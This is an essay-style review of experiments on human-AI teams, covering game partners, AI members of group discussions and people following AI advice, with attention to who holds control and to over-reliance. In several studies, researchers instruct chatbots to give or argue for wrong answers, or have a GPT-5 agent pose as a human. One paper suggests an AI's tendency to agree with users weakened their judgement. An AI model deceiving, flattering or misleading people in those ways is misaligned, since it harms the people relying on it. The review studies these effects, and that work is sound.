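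To find out which moves bothered people, the researchers added a button for marking a partner's last move as questionable. When people marked a play, the card was already known not to fit in 43% of cases, and when they marked a discard, the card was already known to be playable in 13%. The researchers calculated that an agent's teamwork rating fell by about 9 points for each additional percentage point of its moves that discarded a known playable card. Apart from the random agent, no agent did this in more than about 0.5% of its moves when playing with other AI, so the predicted drop across that range is about 4.5 points. The correlation was also no stronger than the one for score.

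An attentive player can recognise these blunders at once, which is useful if the player's role is to catch them. But a good move can also look like a blunder. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, commentators at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but later analysis found it was brilliant. Siu and colleagues propose training AI teammates to avoid moves that people would perceive as irrational, or explaining such moves to people beforehand. The first option makes an agent easier to follow but gives up some of the good moves that its partner wouldn't understand.

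People rate an AI teammate somewhat more favorably when they win. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), participants won 13 of 21 games with an AI partner. The winners' average trust rating was 3.36, compared with 2.44 for those who lost or drew. But the winners still rated the team's cohesion at 2.82, below the neutral score of 3.

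### When people want the machine in charge

In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) gave a robot the authority to assign work, whereas the AI in Dash and Dine and in Hanabi had no authority over anyone. Each participant led a team that included the robot and a human assistant, played by an experimenter. The team assembled a Lego model from kits of parts, and had to fetch each kit from an inspection station before building it. The people could fetch and build, but the robot could only fetch.

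The researchers compared three ways of assigning tasks. Under manual control, the participant assigned every task. Under semi-autonomous control, the participant chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest to itself and the assistant. Under autonomous control, the robot assigned every task, including the participant's. The robot set the order of the tasks in all three conditions, so the conditions differed only in who assigned them.

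In an experiment described in a 2014 conference paper by Gombolay and colleagues, participants preferred to let the robot assign all the work. The researchers had expected people to like this autonomous control least. They had expected people to like semi-autonomous control best, because it would let them choose the work they preferred and still spare them most of the planning. The robot was better at assigning work, and the more authority people had, the less smoothly the team worked and the less they wanted to work with the robot again. Gombolay and colleagues concluded that workers would rather belong to an efficient team than have a role in scheduling that makes it less efficient.

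In a second experiment, a person with the same restricted abilities took the robot's place. Participants valued the human partner more overall, but giving the partner authority over the assignments raised their opinion of the robot more than their opinion of the person. Gombolay and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people don't expect a robot to be able to coordinate a team.

This is the best evidence so far for Burgun's view that letting the expert direct is a large part of cooperating. But the participants gave up only the scheduling, and they still fetched and built. Finding the best schedule under time limits is a hard calculation that a computer can do well in seconds, and the researchers had thought workers might find it a burden. The participants might have wanted more control if they had come to design a Lego model and the robot had designed it for them.

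People's preferences also reveal little about what happens to their abilities. *Examining the Impact of Varying Levels of AI Teammate Influence* (2023) describes an experiment that varied how much influence an AI had over resources it shared with its human teammates. People's performance could stop improving when the AI increased its influence over time, while a decrease could encourage them to improve. A very influential AI also made people feel that they had to think harder.

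This result resembles what happens in models where people lose skill as they delegate more, but it does not confirm those models. An AI that takes a growing share of the resources leaves people less to work with, so their results may level off even if they are still learning. An AI that steps back gives them both more practice and more chances to score. Either way, the result suggests that it matters whether an AI's role is growing or shrinking, as well as how large it is. A system that starts out doing most of the work and gradually hands it over may be better for learners than one that takes on more whenever it can.

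Participants' acceptance of the AI did not consistently follow these effects on their performance and workload. They accepted an influential AI if it used the shared resources in ways that served their personal goals. Players might therefore welcome or resent an AI partner regardless of whether it leaves them room to improve.

In another experiment, researchers built five agents that adapted to people's actions in different ways and to different degrees. Participants preferred agents that took more account of the person's actions to agents that only maximised performance. The researchers found that this consideration could make an agent more likeable without lowering the team's results, and they saw signs that a dislike of inequality influenced people's choices. But an agent can be considerate by working around whatever the person does, and this may not give the person any more influence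 over the final result.

### An AI that decides who moves

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, studied how the AI itself divides control. A person and a language model each have a character in the same small maze, and the team wins as soon as either character reaches the exit. Only one character can move on each turn, and the team should finish in as few turns as possible. The model decides who moves. It has three options:

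- It can move its own character one step.
- It can give the turn to the person and recommend a direction, which the person may follow or ignore.
- It can give the turn to the person without a recommendation.

Each maze is five squares by five and has exactly one path between any two squares, so the two characters' routes to the exit can be compared precisely. The researchers used three starting positions. In the first, the model is five steps from the exit and the person is seven. In the second, both are five steps away. In the third, the person is five steps away and the model is seven. The game ends after ten turns if nobody has reached the exit.

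Suppose the person has the shorter route. If the model gives the person every turn, along with correct directions, and the person follows them, the team finishes in five turns. If the model moves only its own character, the team needs seven. The model has to infer which character is closer, because its instructions do not include this. They also refer to the partner only as a teammate, without specifying that it is a person.

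To interpret the models' choices, Li and colleagues first had each model solve 50 mazes alone. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol took the shortest path every time. Cohere's Command A+ finished every maze, and Qwen 3.8 27B finished all but one. Command R, a Cohere model from 2024, finished only 22% and moved in the right direction about half the time. The researchers then ran 480 shared games, 40 for each model in each starting position. The last three columns of the table show how often a model's first decision was to give the person the turn.

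| Model | Solved alone | Model's route shorter | Routes equal | Person's route shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three capable models gave the person turns mainly when the person was better placed. Command R gave the person many turns wherever the characters stood, about 60% to 65% of the time over whole games. It usually added a recommendation, but well under half of the directions it proposed were right. How often an AI involves people is therefore a poor measure of how well it shares control. By that measure, Command R, the weakest model, looks like the most cooperative partner whenever the person has no advantage.

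No model began by giving the person a turn without a recommendation, and the models almost never did so later. The capable models let the person move when that helped, but kept telling them where to go. The person's position resembles Brian's when Dana dictates his four actions, except that Brian can see the whole board. In hand-and-brain chess, both partners have something to decide, since one names a type of piece and the other chooses the move, but a person given a direction in the maze can only follow or refuse it.

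The models could see the entire maze, while the person saw only a small area around their own character. Advice that came with the turn was therefore useful, and withholding it would usually have slowed the team, so giving it does not mean the models were unwilling to give up control. The person's only possible advantage was being closer to the exit. Because the researchers never gave the person knowledge that the model lacked, the experiment could not show whether a model would let someone who knew better choose the direction.

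When both routes were five steps long, the team could finish just as fast if the person moved and followed correct directions. GPT 5.6 Sol still made almost every move itself in those 40 games and finished each in five turns. There was a good reason for this, since a person might ignore a recommendation or make a mistake. But the same reason applies whenever a reliable AI and a less reliable person are equally well placed. An AI that aims only for the fastest finish will then leave the person with nothing to do, even when letting them take part would probably not slow the team down.

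The person was also a weak safeguard against the models' mistakes. In games where the person started closer, about 93% of the directions GPT 5.6 Sol proposed were right, compared with 99% or more in the other games. For Command A+ the figure was 82%. Players were free to refuse a wrong direction, as Jane was free to refuse the Dispatcher, but from their limited view they would often have had no way to recognise one.

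All four human players co-wrote the paper, knew what it was about and had instructions to finish quickly, so their games are weak evidence of how other people would respond to such a partner. The figures for first decisions are less affected by this, because the model made that decision before the player had done anything, but they are limited by the repeated use of the same mazes. The 40 games in each condition used the same ten mazes, once with each player, so they provide less evidence than 40 independent games would. For GPT 5.6 Sol, the 95% confidence interval around the 82.5% runs from 60% to 100%. Li and colleagues therefore present the link between ability and selective use of the person as an association among four models, which leaves open whether greater ability causes the selective use.

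### How much a short game can show about agency

Games record every move, unlike most workplaces, so researchers can check a person's influence by asking whether the result would have changed if that person had chosen differently. In the maze games with equal routes, GPT 5.6 Sol would have reached the exit in five turns with any partner. A team can therefore score 100% even when one member has no influence on the result.

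Questionnaires measure how much influence or cooperation people feel, which can differ from how much there actually was. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops two scales, one for how cooperative a partner seems and one for how much people feel part of a team. The scales draw on three studies with 409 participants in all, including one in which people played Hanabi with another person or with one of two artificial agents. Such scales can detect the kind of alienation that Other-Play caused. But a player may feel well understood by a partner who would have made the same moves without any hints, or feel ignored in a game whose outcome depended on their hint.

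Most of these experiments are also very short. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people played the cooking game Overcooked with six AI partners, one round of 200 time steps with each. After each round they rated statements about the agent, such as that it had adapted to them or had frequently got in their way. The median session lasted 34 minutes. That is long enough to compare first impressions of different agents, but not to show whether people who work with one system every day learn to predict it or stop paying attention to it.

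The Super Mario experiment shows how much the length of a study can affect its findings. People played with the AI for six one-minute rounds, with a loss of 8% in the first round and none in the last. These results don't show how a team would perform after six months, when its members might have learned to use the AI's extra skill or come to rely on it. The drop in effort could also become more serious over time, since people who try less may practise less.

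The short games show how people and AI divide control better than they show what people lose by giving it up. The players had little reason to care whether they could still collect ingredients or assign fetching tasks a year later, and nobody's job depended on noticing the AI's mistakes. Their willingness to hand over a chore in a laboratory is weak evidence that a nurse or an engineer would be content to hand over the judgements that make up their profession. Researchers would have to let the same people play again without the AI to find out whether its dominance had stopped them from learning or had only left them fewer resources to score with.

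## Experiments with an AI member in group discussion

In a board game or a maze, an AI partner influences people mostly through its moves. In a discussion, it can propose a plan, answer objections and announce what everyone has agreed, as Dana did. Text chats also record who wrote what, so several research groups have added language models to small teams and studied the transcripts.

### An AI that organised the discussion

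For *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (2025), Choi, Samadi and colleagues asked 179 undergraduates to imagine a crash landing on the moon or in a cold wilderness and to rank 15 salvaged items by their value for survival. Thirty-seven teams had three students, and another 37 had two students and an AI member running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Everyone had a random nickname, and each team had 20 minutes to agree on a ranking by text chat.

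The AI did not send significantly more messages than the students, but its messages were nearly three times as long, although it had been instructed to keep them short. Software that sorts words into psychological categories scored the AI's language at 76 for leadership and status, compared with 47 for its human teammates. The AI used "we", "us" and "our" more than twice as often as they did, and "I", "me" and "my" less than a quarter as often. A second method, which compares each message with earlier ones, showed that the AI repeated itself more and added less new information.

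In the transcripts, the AI proposed ways of sorting the items, set priorities and kept asking for agreement. In many teams, the students replied with short affirmations. In one chat, after the AI announced the final list, a student wrote "fire" to say the team had done brilliantly, and the AI took the word literally, replying that fire cannot burn on the moon.

Choi and colleagues conclude that the AI often drove the group's decisions and that students deferred to it, but their evidence is more mixed. Once students recognised the AI, some treated it as a "secretary" and asked it to repeat the list or put it in order, which suggests they were still making the decisions themselves. Other students asked the AI whether an item was important, which is much closer to deference. The AI was also no better than the students at drawing responses from the rest of the team. Choi and colleagues did not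 report how accurate the rankings were, so it is unclear from the experiment whether following the AI helped.

In *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction*, Choi and Nixon (2026) analysed what appear to be the same 74 teams, scoring inequality from 0, when everyone contributes equally, to 1, when one member contributes everything. By word count, teams with an AI scored 0.64 and all-human teams 0.39. By number of turns, they scored 0.20 and 0.28 respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The same conversation can therefore look lopsided when researchers count words and balanced when they count turns.

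### What students felt, and what caused it

The same research group followed this with a trial, *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (2026), in which Nixon, Choi and colleagues randomly assigned students to 17 teams of three students or 16 teams of two students and an AI called Clever Lamarr. Each team had 18 minutes to discuss a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. According to *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (2026), by the management consultant Scott Graffius, the AI talked the most, repeated itself the most and contributed the least new information. Students who worked with it responded less to one another and reported less belonging and lower status than students in all-human teams.

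Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute these differences to the type of team. But students in the mixed teams had only one fellow student to talk to, while the others had two, so part of the loss may come from having one fewer student rather than from the AI. A third set of teams, with two students and no AI, would separate the two explanations.

Students also felt less valued the more the AI dominated their conversation. This finding is only a correlation, because the researchers did not deliberately vary how much the AI talked between teams. Clever Lamarr may have made students feel superfluous, or it may have talked more in teams whose members already had little to say to each other. Graffius makes the same point about causation and adds that the trial had no strong measure of decision quality. The trial is therefore evidence of lost satisfaction, but it does not establish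 whether the AI determined the teams' decisions or reduced their quality.

### Experiments in which the AI did not crowd people out

In *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025), Yan, Jin and colleagues recruited 212 adults online for a ten-minute group discussion about surviving a plane crash in winter. Twenty-eight groups had three people, and the other 64 had two people and a GPT-5 agent that posed as a third. The agent was supportive and looked for consensus in half of these 64 groups, and was contrarian and challenged people's proposals in the other half. Fewer than three in ten participants correctly identified it as an AI.

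People wrote about as much with either agent as they did in all-human groups, and the groups shared the conversation about equally. The researchers had partly built in this balance by limiting the agent's turns. About every 25 seconds, the agent had a 50% chance of posting, and it could never post more than three messages in a row without a human reply. It typically sent 10 or 11 messages, about as many as each person did, although its messages were longer. People therefore kept talking when an AI with limited turns took the third place in the group, but the experiment cannot show how often GPT-5 would have posted if it had chosen when to speak.

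Each participant also ranked the 12 items privately before and after the discussion. The researchers scored each ranking by adding up how many places each item was from its position in an expert's list, so lower scores are better. Random rankings would average about 48, and people's first rankings averaged 46, so most people knew very little about the task. After the discussion, the average was 43 in all-human groups, 37 with the supportive agent and 33 with the contrarian one. When the researchers adjusted for people's first rankings and how they had argued, only the contrarian agent's advantage over the all-human groups was clear.

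People made the second ranking without the AI, but it covered the same 12 items, so they could improve either by learning to reason about survival or by remembering what the agent had recommended. Testing them on a new scenario would have distinguished between the two.

*AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) reports a study of open discussion without a joint decision. Over four days, 221 students wrote comments in nine online threads. Six of the threads had four AI agents each, and one of the agents could respond after every two human comments. In the threads without AI, 63% of participants received no reply, compared with 27% when the agents had no particular character and 21% when the researchers based them on profiles of real Reddit users.

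The students' own comments also became more varied, with their average measured similarity in meaning falling from 0.40 to about 0.30. This is surprising because AI comments were much more alike than human ones in the researchers' simulations (0.54 for agents without profiles, 0.23 for people). The agents may have drawn out different ideas by asking questions and telling stories. Or students may have answered the agents and paid less attention to each other, which would also make their comments less alike. With only three threads per condition, one unusual conversation could have shifted the averages considerably.

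The most favourable results come from *The Cybernetic Teammate*, which describes an experiment with 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In 2024 they spent a day developing products for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a GPT-4 tool. Each pair had one technical and one commercial specialist. Expert judges scored the proposals without knowing who had written them.

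Pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people who worked alone without AI, individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher. The tool clearly helped individuals, who did about as well with it as pairs did without it. Its benefit to pairs was smaller, at about 0.15 standard deviations, and could be due to chance. By the end of the day, enthusiasm, energy and excitement had risen by 0.64 standard deviations among pairs with AI, relative to people working alone without it, compared with 0.27 among pairs without AI. The event was also a training day that employees had signed up for, so they may have enjoyed a new tool more than they would after a year of ordinary use.

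### Why the results differ

| Experiment | When the AI wrote | Its place in the team | What people did or felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | On its own initiative | Replaced a third student | Often replied briefly and used it as a secretary |
| Nixon and colleagues | More than anyone else | Replaced a third student | Felt less belonging and lower status |
| Yan and colleagues | On a schedule with random gaps | Replaced a third person and posed as one | Wrote as much as in all-human groups |
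| Chakraborty and colleagues | After every two human comments | Joined a larger discussion | Raised a wider range of ideas |
| *The Cybernetic Teammate* | When someone prompted it | Served a complete pair as a tool | Felt more enthusiastic |

Neither the strength of the model nor the length of its messages explains the pattern by itself. GPT-4 often took charge of the discussion as a member of student teams, while professionals enjoyed working with it as a tool. Clever Lamarr was limited to 50 tokens per message, or roughly 40 words, and still talked more than anyone else. Yan and colleagues limited how often their agent could post, which probably did more to keep the discussion balanced.

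Whether the AI speaks unprompted seems more important. *The New Social Image* (2026) compared people's impressions of AIs that varied in competence and proactivity. When an AI was both competent and proactive, people often saw it as "boss-like" and felt that it overshadowed the team's leader. A competent but less proactive AI seemed more like a teammate, and a proactive but incompetent one seemed like a subordinate who needed constant correction. This fits the dominant-teammate problem, because Dana also had to be both good at the game and quick to speak. The finding also gives designers a reason to limit when an AI may speak.

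The Procter & Gamble tool also joined two people who would have worked as a pair anyway, whereas the student teams' AI took a human teammate's place. The professionals had experience with their kind of task, while the people in the survival exercise were close to guessing. Because the experiments differ in all these ways at once, comparing them can suggest but not establish why an AI member crowds people out. To establish that, researchers would need to give the same model to similar teams in a single experiment and vary only whether it waited for a prompt.

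### Whether talking most amounts to deciding

How much a member talks doesn't necessarily reflect how much they influence the decision. Someone who reads the agreed list back to the group every few minutes will talk a lot but mostly repeat things and add little new information, much like the AI that Choi and colleagues describe. A quiet member can settle the matter with one good argument. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, the two agents wrote almost the same number of words, about 180 in a typical discussion, yet people's final rankings were nearly five points more accurate with the contrarian agent.

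An AI that responds only when prompted may still supply most of a group's work. Many participants at Procter & Gamble took more than three quarters of the sentences in their proposals almost word for word from the AI. They had written the prompts and could reject the output, so the copying does not prove that they had stopped thinking. But using AI may have weakened their judgement. Each person or pair produced five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people and pairs with AI. *The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests that the AI's tendency to agree with users may have made them less critical, or that people know an idea less well when AI helped develop it.

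The balanced proposals in the same experiment are easy to mistake for evidence of equal influence. Without AI, pairs tended to produce either a technical or a commercial proposal, as if one specialist had prevailed. With AI, most proposals fell in between, and the researchers infer that the tool reduced one colleague's dominance over the other. But people working alone with the AI also produced balanced proposals, whatever their background. The AI may therefore have supplied the balance, and two specialists who accepted its compromise could both have had less influence than they would have had without it.

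An AI can also affect a team without winning any argument. In the experiments reported in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024), teams adopted an AI assistant's terms for the task, and the assistant shifted what they paid attention to. A person who reaches their own conclusion may still have chosen among the options the AI brought up.

Transcripts alone are a poor measure of this kind of influence. Choi and Nixon tried to measure whose ideas a team took up by checking whether later messages resembled them or expressed agreement. The AI scored lower than the students on both measures, which could mean that teams ignored its ideas or that they accepted them without discussion. In the researchers' earlier tests on simulated chats where the group always ignored one speaker's ideas, the measures barely distinguished that speaker from the others. A message that rejects an idea usually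 repeats it, and people write "yeah" whether or not they adopt the idea.

To find out who decides, researchers would need to change what the AI argues for and see whether the team's decision changes with it. Suppose the AI argues for putting the compass third in a randomly chosen half of the teams and ninth in the other half. If the first group's final rankings put the compass at 4.5 on average and the second group's put it at 7.5, a six-place change in the AI's position has moved the decision by three places. The AI then has about half the influence over that item, regardless of how much it wrote. If the decision doesn't move, the AI has no influence over it. Even if everyone on the team felt heard, a shift of all six places would mean that they were carrying out the AI's plan.

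Varying the length of the AI's messages separately would show whether talking more gives it more influence. Researchers would also have to record what each person thought beforehand, as Yan and colleagues did, and have the AI argue for some clearly wrong positions. They could then tell whether a team is using a capable partner well, by following its good arguments and rejecting its bad ones, or following it either way and no longer making the decision itself.

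## Experiments on following AI advice when a person has the final say

In a group discussion everyone influences everyone else, so one member's effect is hard to isolate. Psychologists get a cleaner measure by studying one person and one adviser. The person, called the judge, answers a question alone, sees the adviser's answer, and then gives a final answer. Researchers used this design with human advisers long before they put an AI in the adviser's place. If the answer is a number, they can measure how far the judge moves toward the advice. Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of one half.

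If the question has a right answer, researchers can also count how many changes of mind helped and how many did harm. When the judge and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, there are four possible outcomes, because either of them may be right and the judge may or may not switch. The numbers in the table are invented, and use the same accuracies as the earlier example, 95% for the AI and 80% for a person alone. Brian and Jane answer the same 100 questions, and each disagrees with the AI on 23.

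| Outcome of a disagreement (invented numbers) | Brian | Jane |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person switches (helpful switch) | 19 | 15 |
| AI right, person keeps a wrong answer | 0 | 4 |
| AI wrong, person switches (harmful switch) | 0 | 4 |
| AI wrong, person keeps a right answer | 4 | 0 |
| **Final answers that match the AI's** | 96 | 96 |
| **Final answers that are right** | 99 | 91 |

Brian and Jane both switch 19 times and end up agreeing with the AI on 96 questions. But Brian gets four more right than the AI would have alone, and Jane gets four fewer. So a high rate of agreement doesn't prove either overreliance or good judgement.

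Outside the laboratory, people often ask an AI before they have an answer of their own. This design requires a first answer, which makes participants think before they see the advice. This is a form of cognitive forcing and may make them defer less than they normally would.

### Automation bias before chatbots

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without checking other evidence. Research on it began with cockpits and control rooms. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task that included monitoring gauges. Some had a computer aid that was highly reliable but not perfect. These students made errors of omission, missing events that the aid did not report, and errors of commission, following its recommendations even when these contradicted their training and gauges that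 were always correct. Students without the aid did better at monitoring.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this kind of research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and traced both errors to attention. People with several jobs to do at once take attention away from the one a machine seems to be handling well. This is often sensible, but it makes them less likely to notice a rare failure. They may even look at a gauge that contradicts the machine and not take in what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it.

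### When the combination beats its better half

Automation bias would matter less if people corrected more of the machine's errors than they introduced. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines whether they do, using 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper expresses each comparison as Hedges' g, an effect size equal to the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means one average is 2.3 points below the other.

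On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If only accuracy had mattered, it would usually have been better to have either the person or the AI do the job alone.

The average includes both gains and losses. The combination tended to outperform both people and the AI when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but it tended to fall short of the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

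One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%, so people would have done better to follow the AI every time. In another, classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, at least one of them would have been right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. With the birds, the combination would then have achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement over people alone.

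People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so the losses apply to cases where the weaker partner makes the final decision. Other arrangements could turn out differently, but only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task, too few to show whether that works better. The split also comes from comparing different experiments, whose tasks and participants differed in many ways besides whether the person or the AI was better. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

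Most of those systems were older than today's chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for newer experiments with generative AI and extract the results. The agents found 420 eligible papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers had not tested the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments but remains clearly negative. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only small samples of the agents' work themselves.

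In the same analysis, combinations of people and AI did better, relative to the stronger partner, when they handled different parts of a task. This correlation offers some support for dividing the work, but tasks that are easy to divide may simply suit joint work.

### Recruiters who tried less with a better AI

A person with the final say must also be willing to check the AI's advice. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that a better AI reduces this willingness, because careful work changes fewer decisions. Consider a hypothetical recruiter who, by reading every application closely, would catch half of an AI's errors and introduce none. If the AI is right 75% of the time, close reading raises accuracy to 87.5%. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the recruiter may decide that close reading is no longer worth the effort, and accuracy stays at 85%. A better AI can therefore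 lead to worse decisions even when the recruiter responds sensibly to the smaller benefit of close reading.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. According to *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), the recruiters had to judge applicants' mathematical ability, and the data came from an international test of adult skills. Each applicant therefore had a real maths score to check the recruiters' judgements against.

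According to Big Think, recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly. They did worse than recruiters with the weaker AI and didn't improve over time. Those with the weaker AI stayed more critical and got better at both judging applicants and using the AI. In this experiment, the same drop in effort caused two of the losses in the dominant-teammate problem, since it made decisions worse and kept people from learning.

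A better AI doesn't generally make joint decisions worse, though. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people gained more from AI when it was better than they were (g = 0.74 relative to people alone). The recruiter experiment shows that reduced effort can cancel out an improvement in the AI. This is most likely when the improvement is modest and careful people can catch many of the remaining errors.

### Following wrong answers

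In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. Across three experiments and a small online replication, 1,372 people answered seven questions designed to suggest a quick but wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

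In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short rationale. People opened the chat on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed right answers 93% of the time and wrong answers 80% of the time.

People working alone got 46% of the questions right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was not. Access also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall significantly among those who happened to receive more wrong answers.

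The 80% figure overstates the harm, because some people would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. Shaw and Nave did not record people's first answers, so switches from right to wrong can only be estimated. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points across all questions, including those where people never opened the chat. If the advice affected only people who opened the chat, they lost about 27 right answers for every 100 wrong answers the AI gave them. So in most cases where they followed wrong advice, they would have answered wrongly without it.

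The people with the chatbot also scored slightly higher overall, at about 51%, because right advice helped more than wrong advice hurt. If they had behaved the same way with a different chatbot, it would have raised their scores as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. So surrendering to a chatbot that is usually right can improve results. The more worrying finding is that people's willingness to accept an answer depended little on whether it was correct.

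Divided attention cannot fully explain this, because people had one question at a time and no deadline. In the second experiment, the researchers gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. Their scores fell, but they followed wrong advice about as often (72% of the time) as people without a limit (75%). This suggests that people accept wrong answers from a chatbot even when they have time to check them. It doesn't refute Parasuraman and Manzey, because a shortage of time is different from having several tasks at once.

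In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They still accepted most of the wrong advice, but they rejected it 42% of the time, compared with 20% for participants without rewards or feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they were more discerning rather than just more suspicious.

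### Newer experiments on wrong advice

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports a similar loss of accuracy and rise in confidence on a different task. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose a model that nearly always got these questions wrong, so following its advice could not be a good strategy.

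In the experiment that measured confidence, people without AI or rewards answered 28% of the questions correctly, while those who could ask the AI answered only 10% correctly. Average confidence was 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it. In another experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, and those with it declined only 3%. Paying for right answers and charging for wrong ones made people ask the AI less often and answer more accurately, but they still declined far less often than people without AI.

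A person with the final say can decline to answer. A doctor who would have sent a puzzling case to a specialist may instead accept a plausible diagnosis from an AI. But people have almost no way to check answers to film trivia by reasoning, and participants had no warning that the questions were chosen so that the model would get them wrong. Several newer models answered many of the questions correctly.

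People could learn to distrust a bad adviser if its mistakes became obvious over time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the full judge-then-advice design. Students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a model and answered those five again. The model in the first three experiments was GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims.

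In the third experiment, the model argued for the right answer in each of its first four conversations with some students, and for a wrong answer each time with others. In the fifth, it argued against the student's most confident correct answer. Among students who learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model talked 67% out of their right answer if it had been right earlier and 21% if it had been wrong. Among students who received no feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance, so the model's four wrong answers had not made these students measurably more careful.

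Students were somewhat sensitive to the truth. In the earlier conversations without feedback, the model won them over 81% of the time when it argued for right answers and 48% of the time when it argued for wrong ones. They could sometimes detect a weak argument, but didn't carry that doubt over to the model's next claim. Simply stating which answer was correct was also much less persuasive than a conversation. The model's influence therefore came largely from its skill at arguing, along with any authority people gave it for being an AI.

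Ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to persuade people of wrong answers, so these rates may be higher than in normal use. But the questions had definite answers and the students had already committed to their own, which may have made them harder to persuade. People who ask for advice about a career or a relationship may never find out whether it was right, as in the experiments without feedback.

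### People who ignore good advice

Research on forecasting has often found that people rely too little on a model's advice. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people watch a statistical model make forecasts and then choose whether to bet on the model or on a person. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. However, in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

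These findings are compatible if people start out trusting a machine and lose that trust once they see it fail. Jones and colleagues observed something similar in their last experiment, where every judge received feedback and the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. GPT-5 persuaded 90% of the people who disagreed with it after four accurate conversations, but 55% after two accurate and two inaccurate ones. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. Visible mistakes thus reduced the AI's persuasiveness more than a person's, although the AI with the mixed record was still no less persuasive than the people.

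People can also undervalue good advice without having seen the AI fail. *Дуракам тоже выдали ИИ* (Antipov, 2026) reports an analysis of ChatBench, an experiment in which 643 people answered questions about mathematics, physics and morality, consulted one of two AI models, and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, but people gave the advice only about a quarter of the weight that was optimal under the researchers' mathematical model. GPT-4o was right 88.4% of the time alone and 85.1% with a person. The researchers estimated that better-placed trust would have recovered 2.6 of the 3.3 percentage points lost.

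The same tendency to follow AI advice can look like too much trust in one experiment and too little in another. Suppose someone follows an AI in 80% of disagreements, whoever is right. If the AI is right in 90 disagreements out of 100, this person ignores 18 good answers and accepts 8 bad ones, and seems too sceptical. If it is right in only 10, the same person accepts 72 bad answers and ignores 2 good ones, and seems gullible. Experimenters who plant many wrong answers, as Shaw and Nave did, will therefore tend to find overreliance, and those who show people a strong model's real answers will tend to find underreliance. Telling people to trust AI more or less would reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other, unless they also learn to recognise which answers are wrong.

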